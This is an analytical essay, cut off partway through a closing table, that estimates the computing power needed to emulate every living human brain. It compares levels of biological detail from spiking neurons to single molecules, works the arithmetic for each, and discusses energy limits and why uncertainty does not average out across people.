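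Extra detail can make a model worse if its parameters are wrong. Different combinations of channel densities can produce the same activity in a neuron, so a good match to a recording doesn't prove that the channels are right. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the combinations that work are fairly isolated from one another. A modeller can't average two of them, or set each density roughly, and expect the model to work.

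### Replacing a neuron with a neural network

Another approach is to use machine learning to find the simplification. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London ran a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell with many patterns of input, then trained an artificial neural network to predict the cell's output, millisecond by millisecond, from when spikes reached its synapses.

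Closely matching the detailed model required a network of five to eight layers. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors pass more current once the surrounding membrane is already active, so neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. Much of the neuron's complexity therefore came from this nonlinear effect, not from its branched shape alone.

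The deep network itself takes a lot of compute because it has millions of parameters. If it has 10^7 and uses each for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A brain of 86 billion such neurons needs 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, nearly the same as the arithmetic in the scaled-up Fugaku run.

Later work greatly reduced the size. Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, published in 2023, specifically for this problem. It keeps a fading trace of each synapse's recent input and feeds the traces through a small network into a set of memory variables, which decay at different speeds. It matched the same detailed cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters. The same calculation as before gives:

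**8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 2 × 1,000 = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s**

Emulating everyone alive this way would take 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times less than full electrical detail. The fitted cell had about 1,300 inputs, so a cell with 10,000 would need a larger model, and granule cells would need a much smaller one. The total excludes the computing needed to train the networks.

These networks preserve the relation between incoming and outgoing spikes. Under the definition of emulation used earlier, that might be enough if the chosen level of detail is the spiking neuron, since the network of cells would still have the same causal structure. At the level of ion channels, the replacement would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal variables don't correspond to voltages or channels in particular branches.

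That loss matters most for learning. Calcium and voltage near a synapse help determine whether it strengthens, but training a network only on output spikes does not require it to represent either. It could be trained to predict them too, but it would need more parameters. Each fit describes one cell with one set of synaptic strengths. As those strengths change, the replacement must change in the same way as the original, and the published studies did not test whether it does. Like point neurons, the replacements have no parameter that could be changed to simulate a drug that blocks one type of channel.

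The training target was also a computer model of a rat neuron, so a perfect copy would reproduce every mistake in that model, including any wrong channel densities. Even if each replacement is accurate alone, small errors in spike timing could grow as millions of them drive one another. To test this, researchers would have to run the same large network with the detailed neurons and with their replacements, and include learning in both runs.

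## Chemistry and molecules: 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP/s per person

Models of voltages and ion channels leave out most of what happens inside a neuron. Neurons make and break down proteins, attach chemical tags to them and release signals that drift to neighbouring cells, and some of these reactions determine whether a memory lasts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including this chemistry takes between 10^25 and 10^43 FLOP/s per brain, or 8.3 × 10^34 to 8.3 × 10^52 FLOP/s for everyone alive. A 2025 simulation of one pathway in one synapse, scaled up to a whole brain, gives 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The brain's energy use suggests that numbers this large reflect the work of simulating molecules on a computer rather than computation the brain performs.

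### From metabolites to single molecules

Every row below assumes 10^3 operations per element per step, as the 2008 table does.

| Level | What it adds | Elements | Steps per second | FLOP/s per brain | World total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^16 × 10^2 = 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^34 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^16 × 10^3 = 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^35 |
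| 8 | Ten states for each protein | 10^16 × 10^3 × 10 = 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 8.3 × 10^36 |
| 9 | A hundred states or locations for each substance | 10^16 × 10^3 × 100 = 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 8.3 × 10^39 |
| 10 | The position of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 8.3 × 10^52 |

The products are correct, but the 10^16 looks like a slip. In the row for electrical detail, the brain has 10^15 compartments with 10 variables each, or 10^16 variables, but the next row starts from 10^16 compartments. With 10^15 compartments, levels 6 to 9 would each need a tenth as much: 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^29 FLOP/s.

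The time steps at level 6 are also shorter than most of the chemistry requires. Ten thousand steps a second suits ion channels, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that the body's metabolites mostly change over seconds or longer. Updating all 10^18 concentrations ten times a second would take 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than the electrical model takes. Calcium and neurotransmitters do change within milliseconds. If five of the hundred substances in each compartment needed the short steps, they would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP/s, a twentieth of the published figure.

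Some signals don't need a separate value in every compartment either. Simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite suggest that dopamine from a single release can reach receptors 20 micrometres away and has a half-life of about 100 ms. A grid of 10-micrometre cubes could follow such a substance. For the 200 or so known signalling chemicals, with 1,000 steps a second, that takes:

**1.4 × 10^12 cubes × 200 × 10^3 operations × 10^3 steps = 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s**

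This is about 3% of the compute for full electrical detail, but it doesn't include the compute needed to work out what each chemical does inside the cells.

The published figure for proteins could be too low. Level 7 allows for 1,000 proteins and metabolites combined. One database lists about 3,000 proteins at human synapses, though many probably play no part in signalling. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that at most about 35,000 types of protein are directly involved in signalling between and within neurons. Tracking all of those in every compartment would take 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP/s instead of 10^26.

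### A step every femtosecond

Going from level 9 to level 10 raises the requirement by 13 orders of magnitude. Four of these come from the larger number of elements, and nine from taking 10^15 steps a second instead of 10^6.

Steps of 10^-15 seconds, or one femtosecond, are typical of molecular dynamics. This method treats a molecule as a set of atoms held together by spring-like bonds. At each step, the program adds up the forces F on an atom of mass m, then changes its velocity v and position x:

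**v ← v + (F/m) × dt; x ← x + v × dt**

The fastest bonds vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds, so a time step much longer than 1 femtosecond would miss the vibration and make the calculation become unstable. A model of this kind also has to move individual atoms rather than whole molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10^26 atoms. At 10^3 operations per atom per step and 10^15 steps per second, the model would need 10^44 FLOP/s.

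Level 10 also covers a simpler kind of model, in which each molecule is a point that wanders at random. In a step of length dt, the point moves along each axis by a random distance with a standard deviation of √(2 × D × dt), where D measures how fast the substance diffuses. For a small ion with D = 200 square micrometres per second, a step of one microsecond gives a typical movement of 20 nanometres, which is short compared with the width of a synapse. A million steps a second is then enough:

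**10^25 molecules × 10^3 operations × 10^6 steps = 10^34 FLOP/s**

That is a billion times less than the published figure but still too high, because most of the 10^25 molecules are water. Random-walk models leave water out and represent its effect through the diffusion coefficient, D.

Memory would be a problem whatever the length of the time step. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes per molecule, mostly for position and velocity, which comes to 3.1 × 10^26 bytes for one brain. They give no FLOP/s figure for the last level, quantum interactions, because simulating it would require a quantum computer.

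### One synapse, molecule by molecule

Researchers have built random-walk models of single synapses. One recent paper, which includes a running time, models long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense activity. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on a dendrite. Strong activity lets calcium into the spine, where it binds to a protein called calmodulin, and the pair switches on an enzyme called CaMKII. Each CaMKII complex has 12 subunits, which can attach phosphate groups to one another and so stay active after the calcium has gone. A second enzyme, PP1, removes the phosphates.

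In *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* (2025), Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues simulated this pathway in a spine of 0.016 cubic micrometres, with a shape taken from electron microscope images. They used MCell4, a program described in *MCell4 with BioNetGen* (Husar, Ordyan and colleagues, 2024). MCell moves every molecule and ion separately as a point. It converts the measured speed of each reaction into a probability and draws random numbers to decide which reactions happen, according to *Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries*.

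The numbers of molecules in a spine are small. Bartol and colleagues started with 60 CaMKII complexes, 290 calmodulin molecules and 12 PP1 molecules. At the resting calcium concentration of about 100 nanomolar, a spine of this size holds on average one free calcium ion, so a smoothly varying concentration, as in levels 6 and 7, describes its calcium poorly.

Level 8 allows ten states per protein, but Bartol and colleagues calculate that a single CaMKII complex can be in about 18^12, or 10^15, states, depending on what each subunit has bound. No program could keep a variable for every one. MCell4 stores only the complexes that exist and applies a short list of rules to them, so it never handles more than 60 states at a time.

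The team ran the simulation 50 times with different random numbers. The 50 runs, each covering 11 seconds of activity, took 7 to 10 days on 50 nodes of a cluster. If each run had a node to itself, it went 55,000 to 79,000 times slower than real time. Converting this to FLOP/s depends on how many processor cores each run used and how fast they were. With one to ten cores at an assumed 10^10 FLOP/s each, real time would take:

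**Low: 55,000 × 1 × 10^10 = 5.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per synapse**
**High: 79,000 × 10 × 10^10 = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s per synapse**

A brain with 3 × 10^14 synapses would need 1.7 × 10^29 to 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP/s, and the world's population would need 1.4 × 10^39 to 2.0 × 10^40. The published estimate of 10^30 FLOP/s for level 9 falls inside the range for one brain. The time steps may also match, since level 9 is listed at a million steps per second and the group's 2015 calcium model, described in *Computational reconstitution of spine calcium transients from individual proteins*, advanced one microsecond at a time.

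Still, the two figures describe very different amounts of chemistry. Level 9 includes 1,000 proteins and metabolites, while the simulation followed one pathway with a handful of proteins. Researchers have linked about 200 chemical species to synaptic plasticity, and adding them could raise the simulation's compute requirement by one or two orders of magnitude. On the other hand, most of the simulated molecules were in a cylinder that Bartol and colleagues attached to the spine to represent the dendrite. The cylinder held about 10,300 calmodulin molecules, compared with 290 in the spine. Several spines share such a stretch of dendrite in a real neuron, so multiplying the simulation's requirement by the number of synapses counts much of the dendrite more than once. However, the scaled figure omits the chemistry of cell bodies, axons and glia.

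### Proteins and microtubules as computing elements

Sandberg and Bostrom list two other estimates that assume the brain's real computing elements are smaller than neurons. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that these elements might even be individual proteins, and he counted 10^17 of them per brain. The resulting estimate is 10^23 FLOP/s per brain, or a million operations per protein per second, which gives a world total of 8.3 × 10^32 FLOP/s.

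The protein count is much too low. At 290 molecules per spine, calmodulin alone would number 9 × 10^16 across 3 × 10^14 synapses. Cells typically contain a few million proteins per cubic micrometre, which suggests roughly 3 × 10^21 in a brain and, at Thagard's rate, 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. The assumption that every protein computes something is even weaker, because many only hold the cell in shape or supply it with energy.

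In 2006 the physicist Jack Tuszynski proposed a larger figure based on microtubules, the stiff protein tubes that support a cell and serve as tracks for transport. If each dimer, the pair of proteins from which the tubes are built, stores one bit, a brain holds 8 × 10^19 bits, or 10^19 bytes. One operation per byte every nanosecond gives 10^28 FLOP/s, or 8.3 × 10^37 for everyone. Counting one operation per bit would raise both numbers eightfold.

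Others, notably Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, have proposed that quantum effects play an important role in the brain, and Hameroff has located them in microtubules. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a brain has 10^16 microtubules, and that storing one quantum bit in each would put emulation out of reach of any ordinary computer, because the number of values to store doubles with every added bit. Their count is wrong. They assume 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons that fill a thirtieth of the brain. Those inputs give:

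**7.1 × 4.7 × 10^13 cubic micrometres ÷ 769 = 4.3 × 10^11 microtubules**

The published 10^16 is close to the total *length* of microtubule, in micrometres, that the whole brain would contain at that density. The correction doesn't make this feasible on an ordinary computer, since 2^(4.3 × 10^11) is also far too large.

Most neuroscientists reject the quantum version. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules and in ions during a spike would lose coherence within 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural activity. Defenders reply that some mechanism might protect these states. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry.

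Tegmark's result does not affect Tuszynski's estimate, which needs only classical switching. Sandberg and Bostrom object to that estimate on evolutionary grounds. If a small patch of tissue had so much computing capacity, it would be hard to explain why animals grow large brains, which use a lot of energy.

### Whether an emulation needs the molecules

The best reason to include some chemistry is memory. Long-term changes in synapses require neurons to switch genes on and make new proteins, and Sandberg and Bostrom say nobody knows whether a model can reproduce every form of learning without simulating those genes. Small molecular differences can also affect how people think. Drugs often act on a single type of receptor, and some studies have linked differences in cognition to a common variant of the COMT gene, which changes one amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine.

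The chemistry can be sensitive to a difference of a few molecules. When Bartol and colleagues roughly halved the amount of PP1 in their simulation, from 12 molecules to about 6, the number of CaMKII subunits still carrying a phosphate at the start of a second burst of activity rose from 90 to 192. Effects this small can in principle spread to behavior, because stimulating a single neuron sometimes changes an animal's decision about what it senses.

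But a molecule can matter to behaviour without requiring much computation. Carlsmith argues that most chemical signals are too slow, too widespread or too infrequent to add much. A nerve terminal may need some 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. If every neuron released one packet a second, and each packet took a million operations to process, the total would be only 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s per person. The COMT variant might need no extra operations, only a different value for how fast dopamine disappears.

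Random thermal motion is part of the noise that makes extra precision pointless. It has an energy of about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules at brain temperature, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect smaller differences in energy not to matter unless something isolates them or they act extremely fast. The 50 runs of the spine model began from the same spine and received the same pattern of presynaptic spikes, but the number of subunits with phosphates varied widely. A real synapse would vary as much, so the brain can't depend on the exact outcome at any one synapse. A model that drew a random outcome from the right distribution would work as well as one that followed every collision.

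People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water, even after their brain activity stopped for a time. This shows that memory and personality don't depend on uninterrupted electrical activity. It is weaker evidence about the role of chemistry, because the cold preserved the synapses and their proteins.

Some chemical detail may also be redundant. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the 200 species involved in plasticity might carry out only a few functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. In the spine simulation, the loss of phosphates after a burst fits a simple exponential decay. An emulation could represent this decay with one variable per synapse and one time constant. At ten operations per synapse per second, this would take 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, around 10^14 times less than simulating the molecules.

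It is unclear which time constant to use. The estimate is about 2 seconds if PP1 can reach the phosphates while calmodulin is attached, and 60 seconds if calmodulin blocks PP1 completely and binds more tightly once the phosphate is in place. Bartol and colleagues say that experiments have not adequately tested which is true, and they propose measuring it with purified proteins. Detailed chemistry may therefore be needed to work out the rules of a simpler model, even if the emulation never simulates that chemistry. Researchers would have to do that work for each type of synapse, not for each of 8.3 billion people.

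This kind of simplification could still fail. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that scientists separate fast and slow processes partly because of the limits of experiments and computers, but that the two interact in a real brain. Chemical networks with two stable states in a larger volume can also become unstable below about one femtolitre, and the simulated spine is 60 times smaller than that. Replacing the spine's chemistry with a stable on-off switch would reduce the compute needed but make the model wrong. Bartol and colleagues found no lasting switch of this kind.

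### What 20 watts allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computation that can pay for. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

**1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit**

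Twenty watts therefore allows at most 20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bit erasures per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many useful operations per second.

Every estimate in this section's first table exceeds the limit, level 6 by a factor of 1,500 and level 10 by a factor of more than 10^21. Tuszynski's microtubules would give off at least 30 megawatts of heat if each of their 10^28 operations per second erased a bit, so they can't be switching irreversibly at that rate inside a human head.

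A molecular simulation can exceed the limit without contradiction, because a computer has to calculate every movement that the brain's molecules make without any arithmetic. Even a glass of water, which computes nothing, takes almost as much computation to simulate as a brain. A 250-gram glass of water contains 8 × 10^24 molecules, and the formula for level 10 gives 8 × 10^42 FLOP/s for simulating it.

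Neurons probably operate far below the limit. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the energy needed to send nerve signals along a fibre to estimate 2 × 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. At 20 watts, each operation would use 10^-14 joules, over three million times Landauer's minimum.

Carlsmith uses Landauer's limit as an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match what a brain can do. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and not all the experts he consulted were confident in it. The weak point is the step from erased bits to FLOP/s. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for reversible operations, which erase nothing, so a brain that used them could do more computing for the same energy. A detailed model of a physical process may also need a great many FLOP/s even if the process erases few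 bits and uses very little energy, a problem Carlsmith acknowledges when he discusses the energy used for learning.

The energy limit is a reason to expect that some description much coarser than molecules captures what the brain computes. It doesn't identify that description, and it doesn't limit the compute needed for an emulation at the chemical level.

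## Which assumptions produce the spread

Estimates of the compute needed to emulate everyone run from about 10^25 to 10^53 FLOP/s, and most of that range comes from the assumed level of detail. A finer level usually means more things to track, more arithmetic for each and more updates per second. The number of people hardly affects the range. A large population doesn't make the total more certain, because if one brain needs a given level of detail, the others presumably do too.

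### The cases side by side

The table assumes 8.3 billion people and counts only arithmetic, not the extra hardware that sits idle while it waits for data.

| Model | FLOP/s per brain | World total (FLOP/s) | What it tracks | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations, level 3 | 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 | Average activity of groups of neurons | Individual neurons and spikes |
| Point neurons, merged synapses | 2 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^25 | One voltage per neuron, spikes | Dendrites, ion channels, learning |
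| Five compartments, event-driven synapses | 3.1 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^27 | Five voltages per neuron, short-term synaptic changes | Long-term learning, neuromodulators, glia |
| Small trained networks in place of neurons | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^28 | Each cell's incoming and outgoing spikes | Voltages and channels inside the cell |
| Point neurons, every synapse updated | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 | A separate state for each synapse | Dendrites, ion channels |
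| Five compartments, every synapse updated | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^29 | Same as the event-driven version | Same as the event-driven version |
| Mouse cortex run, scaled by neurons | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.9 × 10^31 | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Active dendrites, learning |
| Full electrical detail, level 5 | 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^31 | Voltage along every branch | Most chemistry |
| Metabolites, level 6 | 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^34 | 100 concentrations per compartment | Proteins |
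| Proteins, level 7 | 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^35 | 1,000 concentrations per compartment | Protein states |
| Protein states, level 8 | 10^27 | 8.3 × 10^36 | Ten states per protein | Positions inside the cell |
| One synaptic pathway, scaled up | 1.7 × 10^29 to 2.4 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^39 to 2.0 × 10^40 | Single molecules of a few proteins | Most other proteins |
| Protein locations, level 9 | 10^30 | 8.3 × 10^39 | 100 states or locations per substance | Single molecules |
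| Single molecules, level 10 | 10^43 | 8.3 × 10^52 | The position of every molecule | Quantum effects |

Zanichelli and colleagues say the 2008 estimates cover 15 orders of magnitude, from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s per brain. Adding the single-molecule row widens the range to 28 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith gives a range for modelling the brain's mechanisms that starts at 10^13 FLOP/s. Including it would widen the spread to 30, although he was estimating the compute needed to match a brain's abilities, which need not involve emulation. If an emulation has to model individual neurons but no chemistry beyond ion channels, the range is 2 × 10^15 to 10^22, a little under seven orders of magnitude.

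Estimates made at the same level agree much more closely. Sandberg and Bostrom list several that multiply the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and a rate. Ray Kurzweil (1999) assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Dix (2005) assumed 10^10 neurons with 10,000 synapses each and 100 cycles per second, which gives 10^16. Malickas (1996) assumed 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 cycles per second, which gives a range of 10^15 to 10^18. The synapse count accounts for two orders of magnitude of that range and the rate for one.

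*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^16 per person from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, which would make the world total 8.3 × 10^25. The paper offers this as a rough yardstick, not as the compute needed to reproduce a mind, and notes that including dendrites, neuromodulators and glia would add orders of magnitude. Such ranges are narrow because each assumes a single level of biological detail.

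### Elements, operations and time steps

The 2008 estimates are products of three numbers, so the spread between any two of them splits exactly.

| Level | Elements | Operations per element per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, populations | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 9, protein locations | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

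The compute estimates for levels 3 and 9 differ by 15 orders of magnitude. The number of elements accounts for 8 of these, the time step for 4 and the operations per element for 3. Levels 3 and 10 differ by 28 orders of magnitude, with the time step accounting for 13 and the number of elements for 12. Simulating molecular motion as random walks, with a million steps per second instead of 10^15, would lower the top estimate to 10^34 and the spread to 19 orders of magnitude.

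A more detailed model can add a great deal of arithmetic without adding anything useful. Carlsmith's example is the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Programmers have also simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. The simulated chip ran at about 1 kHz on a computer running at about 1 GHz, so each simulated clock cycle took about a million real ones.

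Even simulating individual neurons might be more detail than necessary. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper suggesting that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. He finds it plausible that models without individual neurons could match a brain's performance with less than 10^13 FLOP/s, or less than 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s for all living humans. Such a model wouldn't meet the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation.

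### Changing one assumption at a time

The five-compartment model makes a convenient baseline because it lies between the simplest networks and full electrical detail. Its cost is:

**FLOP/s = neurons × compartments × 69 × steps per second + synapses × FLOP/s per synapse**

The baseline emulation of one brain has 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, and runs at 10^4 steps per second. Each synapse takes 80,000 FLOP/s if the program updates it at every step, or 100 FLOP/s if it updates only when a spike arrives, at one spike per second. The starting points are 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s with updates at every step and 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s with updates only on spikes. Each row below changes only one assumption and gives the resulting change in orders of magnitude in brackets.

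| Assumption | Change | Every synapse updated | Event-driven synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | None to 10^5 variables per compartment | 1.4 × 10^19 to 4.3 × 10^23 (4.5) | 3.1 × 10^17 to 4.3 × 10^23 (6.1) |
| Compartments per neuron | 1 to 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 to 6.1 × 10^20 (1.6) | 7.6 × 10^16 to 5.9 × 10^20 (3.9) |
| Time step | 0.1 ms to 0.001 ms | 1.4 × 10^19 to 1.4 × 10^21 (2.0) | 3.1 × 10^17 to 3.0 × 10^19 (2.0) |
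| Synaptic updating | Event-driven to every step | 3.1 × 10^17 to 1.4 × 10^19 (1.6) | The same comparison |
| Plasticity | None to calcium updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 to 2.7 × 10^19 (0.3) | 3.1 × 10^17 to 1.4 × 10^19 (1.6) |
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^18 to 8.0 × 10^19 (1.0) | 3.1 × 10^17 to 4.0 × 10^17 (0.1) |
| Population | 8 to 10 billion | World total only (0.1) | World total only (0.1) |

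For example, 10,000 compartments per neuron take 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 69 × 10^4 = 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The chemistry row uses the 1,000 substances and 100 states or locations of level 9, with 1,000 operations for each variable at each step:

**8.6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^5 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP/s**

This probably understates the effect of chemistry, because five compartments are too few to separate one synapse's chemistry from another's.

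Chemistry has the largest effect in both columns and population the smallest, but the order of the other assumptions depends on the baseline. An assumption has a large effect only if it changes the largest term in the sum. When the program updates every synapse at every step, synapses take 98% of the arithmetic, so ten times as many synapses need almost ten times the compute. In the event-driven version, neurons take most of the arithmetic, so ten times as many synapses add only about 30% to the compute, and the number of compartments matters far more.

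The saving from event-driven synapses also depends on how the neurons are modeled. Point neurons need so little other computation that event-driven updating can cut the program's compute from 10^19 to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or by 3.7 orders of magnitude. Event-driven updating saves nothing on electrical synapses, where current flows directly between cells even when neither is firing. One of the experts Carlsmith consulted suggested updating these connections at every time step. At one spike per second, they would then have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to avoid dominating the total with 1 ms steps, and ten thousand times rarer with 0.1 ms steps.

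Simulating plasticity could eliminate the event-driven model's reduction in compute. If the program has to update calcium at every synapse every 0.1 ms, the model would again need 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Updating calcium once a millisecond, which is probably often enough, would add only 0.7 orders of magnitude to the event-driven estimate.

The best argument for very short time steps comes from hearing. Neurons in an owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If the whole brain needed 10-microsecond steps, the total would rise about tenfold. Carlsmith thinks such precision may be too rare to change the whole-brain figure much, or may come from combining many less precise inputs.

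Hardware efficiency also widens the spread, independently of any biological assumption. To run in real time, the Fudan University simulation would need hardware with a peak capacity almost 7,000 times the arithmetic it performs, a difference of 3.8 orders of magnitude. That is about as large as the effect of going from one compartment to 10,000 in the event-driven model. Two estimates for the same kind of neuron can therefore look incompatible only because one is of the arithmetic performed and the other is of peak hardware capacity.

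### Why billions of people don't average the error away

Adding up many uncertain quantities often gives a fairly certain total, because some of the errors are too high and others too low. If the compute per person has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the errors for N people are independent, then:

**Relative error of the total = (σ/μ) ÷ √N**

In the four male brains behind the figure of 86 billion neurons, the standard deviation of the neuron count was 9.4% of the mean. If the compute needed per person varied by that much, independently, the standard error of the total for 8.3 billion people would be about 0.0001%, which is 9.4% divided by the square root of the population (about 91,000).

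Uncertainty about the level of detail behaves differently because everyone's brain works in much the same way. If an emulation of one person fails without protein chemistry, emulations of the rest will almost certainly fail too. The world total is then N × c, where c is the same unknown requirement for each person, and:

**log(world total) = log N + log c**

The number of living humans, N, is known to within about 0.1 orders of magnitude. If c, the compute needed to emulate one brain in real time, is uncertain by 15 orders of magnitude, so is the total. Summing over many brains doesn't average out the error, because the same estimate of c is used for each one. Summing over the neurons in a brain doesn't either, because an error in the neuron model affects billions of cells at once.

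The same problem affects calculations that start from a supply of compute instead of a population. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects the capacity of the world's AI chips and estimates how many AI systems with mind-like traits could run on a share of it. The arithmetic is similar, although these systems are not brain emulations. If each system needs ten times as much compute as Shiller assumes, the same chips can support only a tenth as many.

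Errors in different assumptions can also be correlated. Carlsmith points out that if synapses perform complicated computations that nobody can simplify, dendrites probably do too. He also has the impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity consistently. If three factors each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, their product has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, orders of magnitude when they are independent and 3 when they are perfectly correlated. Varying one assumption at a time can therefore understate the range of possible totals.

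The level of detail could still vary within a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for an emulation that models some parts more finely than others. If 1% of the brain needed metabolites, at a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for a whole brain, and the rest needed only electrical detail, at 10^22, the total would be:

**0.01 × 10^25 + 0.99 × 10^22 = 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP/s**

The small part of the brain that needs simulated chemistry would take about 90% of the compute. That part is presumably the same in everyone, so the effect doesn't average out across people.

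### Whether the compute grows in proportion to the number of people

Multiplying the compute for one emulation by the population assumes that each additional emulation needs as much compute as the first. AI systems, however, can share hardware and learned weights. Shiller gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that carries on the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. All hundred use the same weights, so the computer can read a weight from memory once and apply it to several conversations.

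Emulations could share their equations and code, but every update also uses one person's synaptic strengths and neuron states. Even two people with identical brains would need separate runs as soon as they saw different things. The computation needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of people.

Finding the right equations is an exception, because researchers only have to do it once. Suppose that calibrating the model required running a whole brain at 10^30 FLOP/s for one day, or 8.6 × 10^34 operations. That is about 10^25 operations for each of 8.3 billion people, as many as an event-driven five-compartment emulation performs in a year. Calibration would then be a serious obstacle to the first emulation but would add little to the compute needed to keep everyone's emulation running.

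Communication is unlikely to stop total compute from scaling in proportion to the number of people. The neurons in one brain exchange something like 10^14 spike deliveries per second, so splitting a brain across more chips soon causes delays. Separate brains exchange information only through the senses and the body, which carry far less. An optic nerve, for example, has about a million fibres. Operators could therefore run each brain on its own group of machines, with only modest links between groups.

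Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. People in the same virtual room could share part of that computation, such as the movement of objects, though each would need a separate view. Leaving the environment out of world totals makes no practical difference if each brain takes 10^22 FLOP/s. If each brain takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, as in the simplest spiking network, an environment that took 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per person would add a quarter to the total.

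### How experts have weighted the levels

The informal poll at the May 2007 Oxford workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. AI Impacts matches these levels to 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s per brain. Emulating everyone alive would then take 8.3 × 10^27 to 8.3 × 10^34 FLOP/s, a spread of seven orders of magnitude even within the consensus.

Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many participants chose each level. They thank 13 participants by name, including the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Toby Ord, and specialists in neuroscience and computing. The question was about the resolution an emulation would need, and the FLOP/s figures come from the 2008 table.

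In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) turned the consensus into probabilities to forecast when emulation might arrive. He generated 100,000 random scenarios. For each one, he drew a level of detail from a distribution centred around detailed electrophysiology, with "a variance of one level", and looked up the compute it required in the 2008 estimates. He also drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and calculated when it would buy enough computing power.

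Sandberg concluded that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the protein level. But 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second, while the 2008 table gives 10^26 FLOP/s for proteins. He probably meant about 10^27 operations per second.

The successful scenarios are a poor guide to how much compute an emulation needs, because they leave out the roughly 20% of runs in which hardware never became good enough. Those runs had presumably drawn the finest levels. The distribution the program drew from at the start is a better summary of Sandberg's view.

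### A distribution for the world total

Sandberg doesn't state the exact centre of his distribution, so the table below assumes a normal distribution centred on level 5 with a standard deviation of one level, and rounds each draw to the nearest whole level. Level 4, for instance, covers draws between 3.5 and 4.5. These are 1.5 to 0.5 standard deviations below the centre and have a probability of 0.309 − 0.067 = 0.242. The world total for level 4 uses the 10^19 FLOP/s per brain that the 2008 inputs imply, rather than the published 10^18.

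| Level | Probability | World total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or coarser | 7% | 8.3 × 10^24 or less |
| 4, spiking neurons | 24% | 8.3 × 10^28 |
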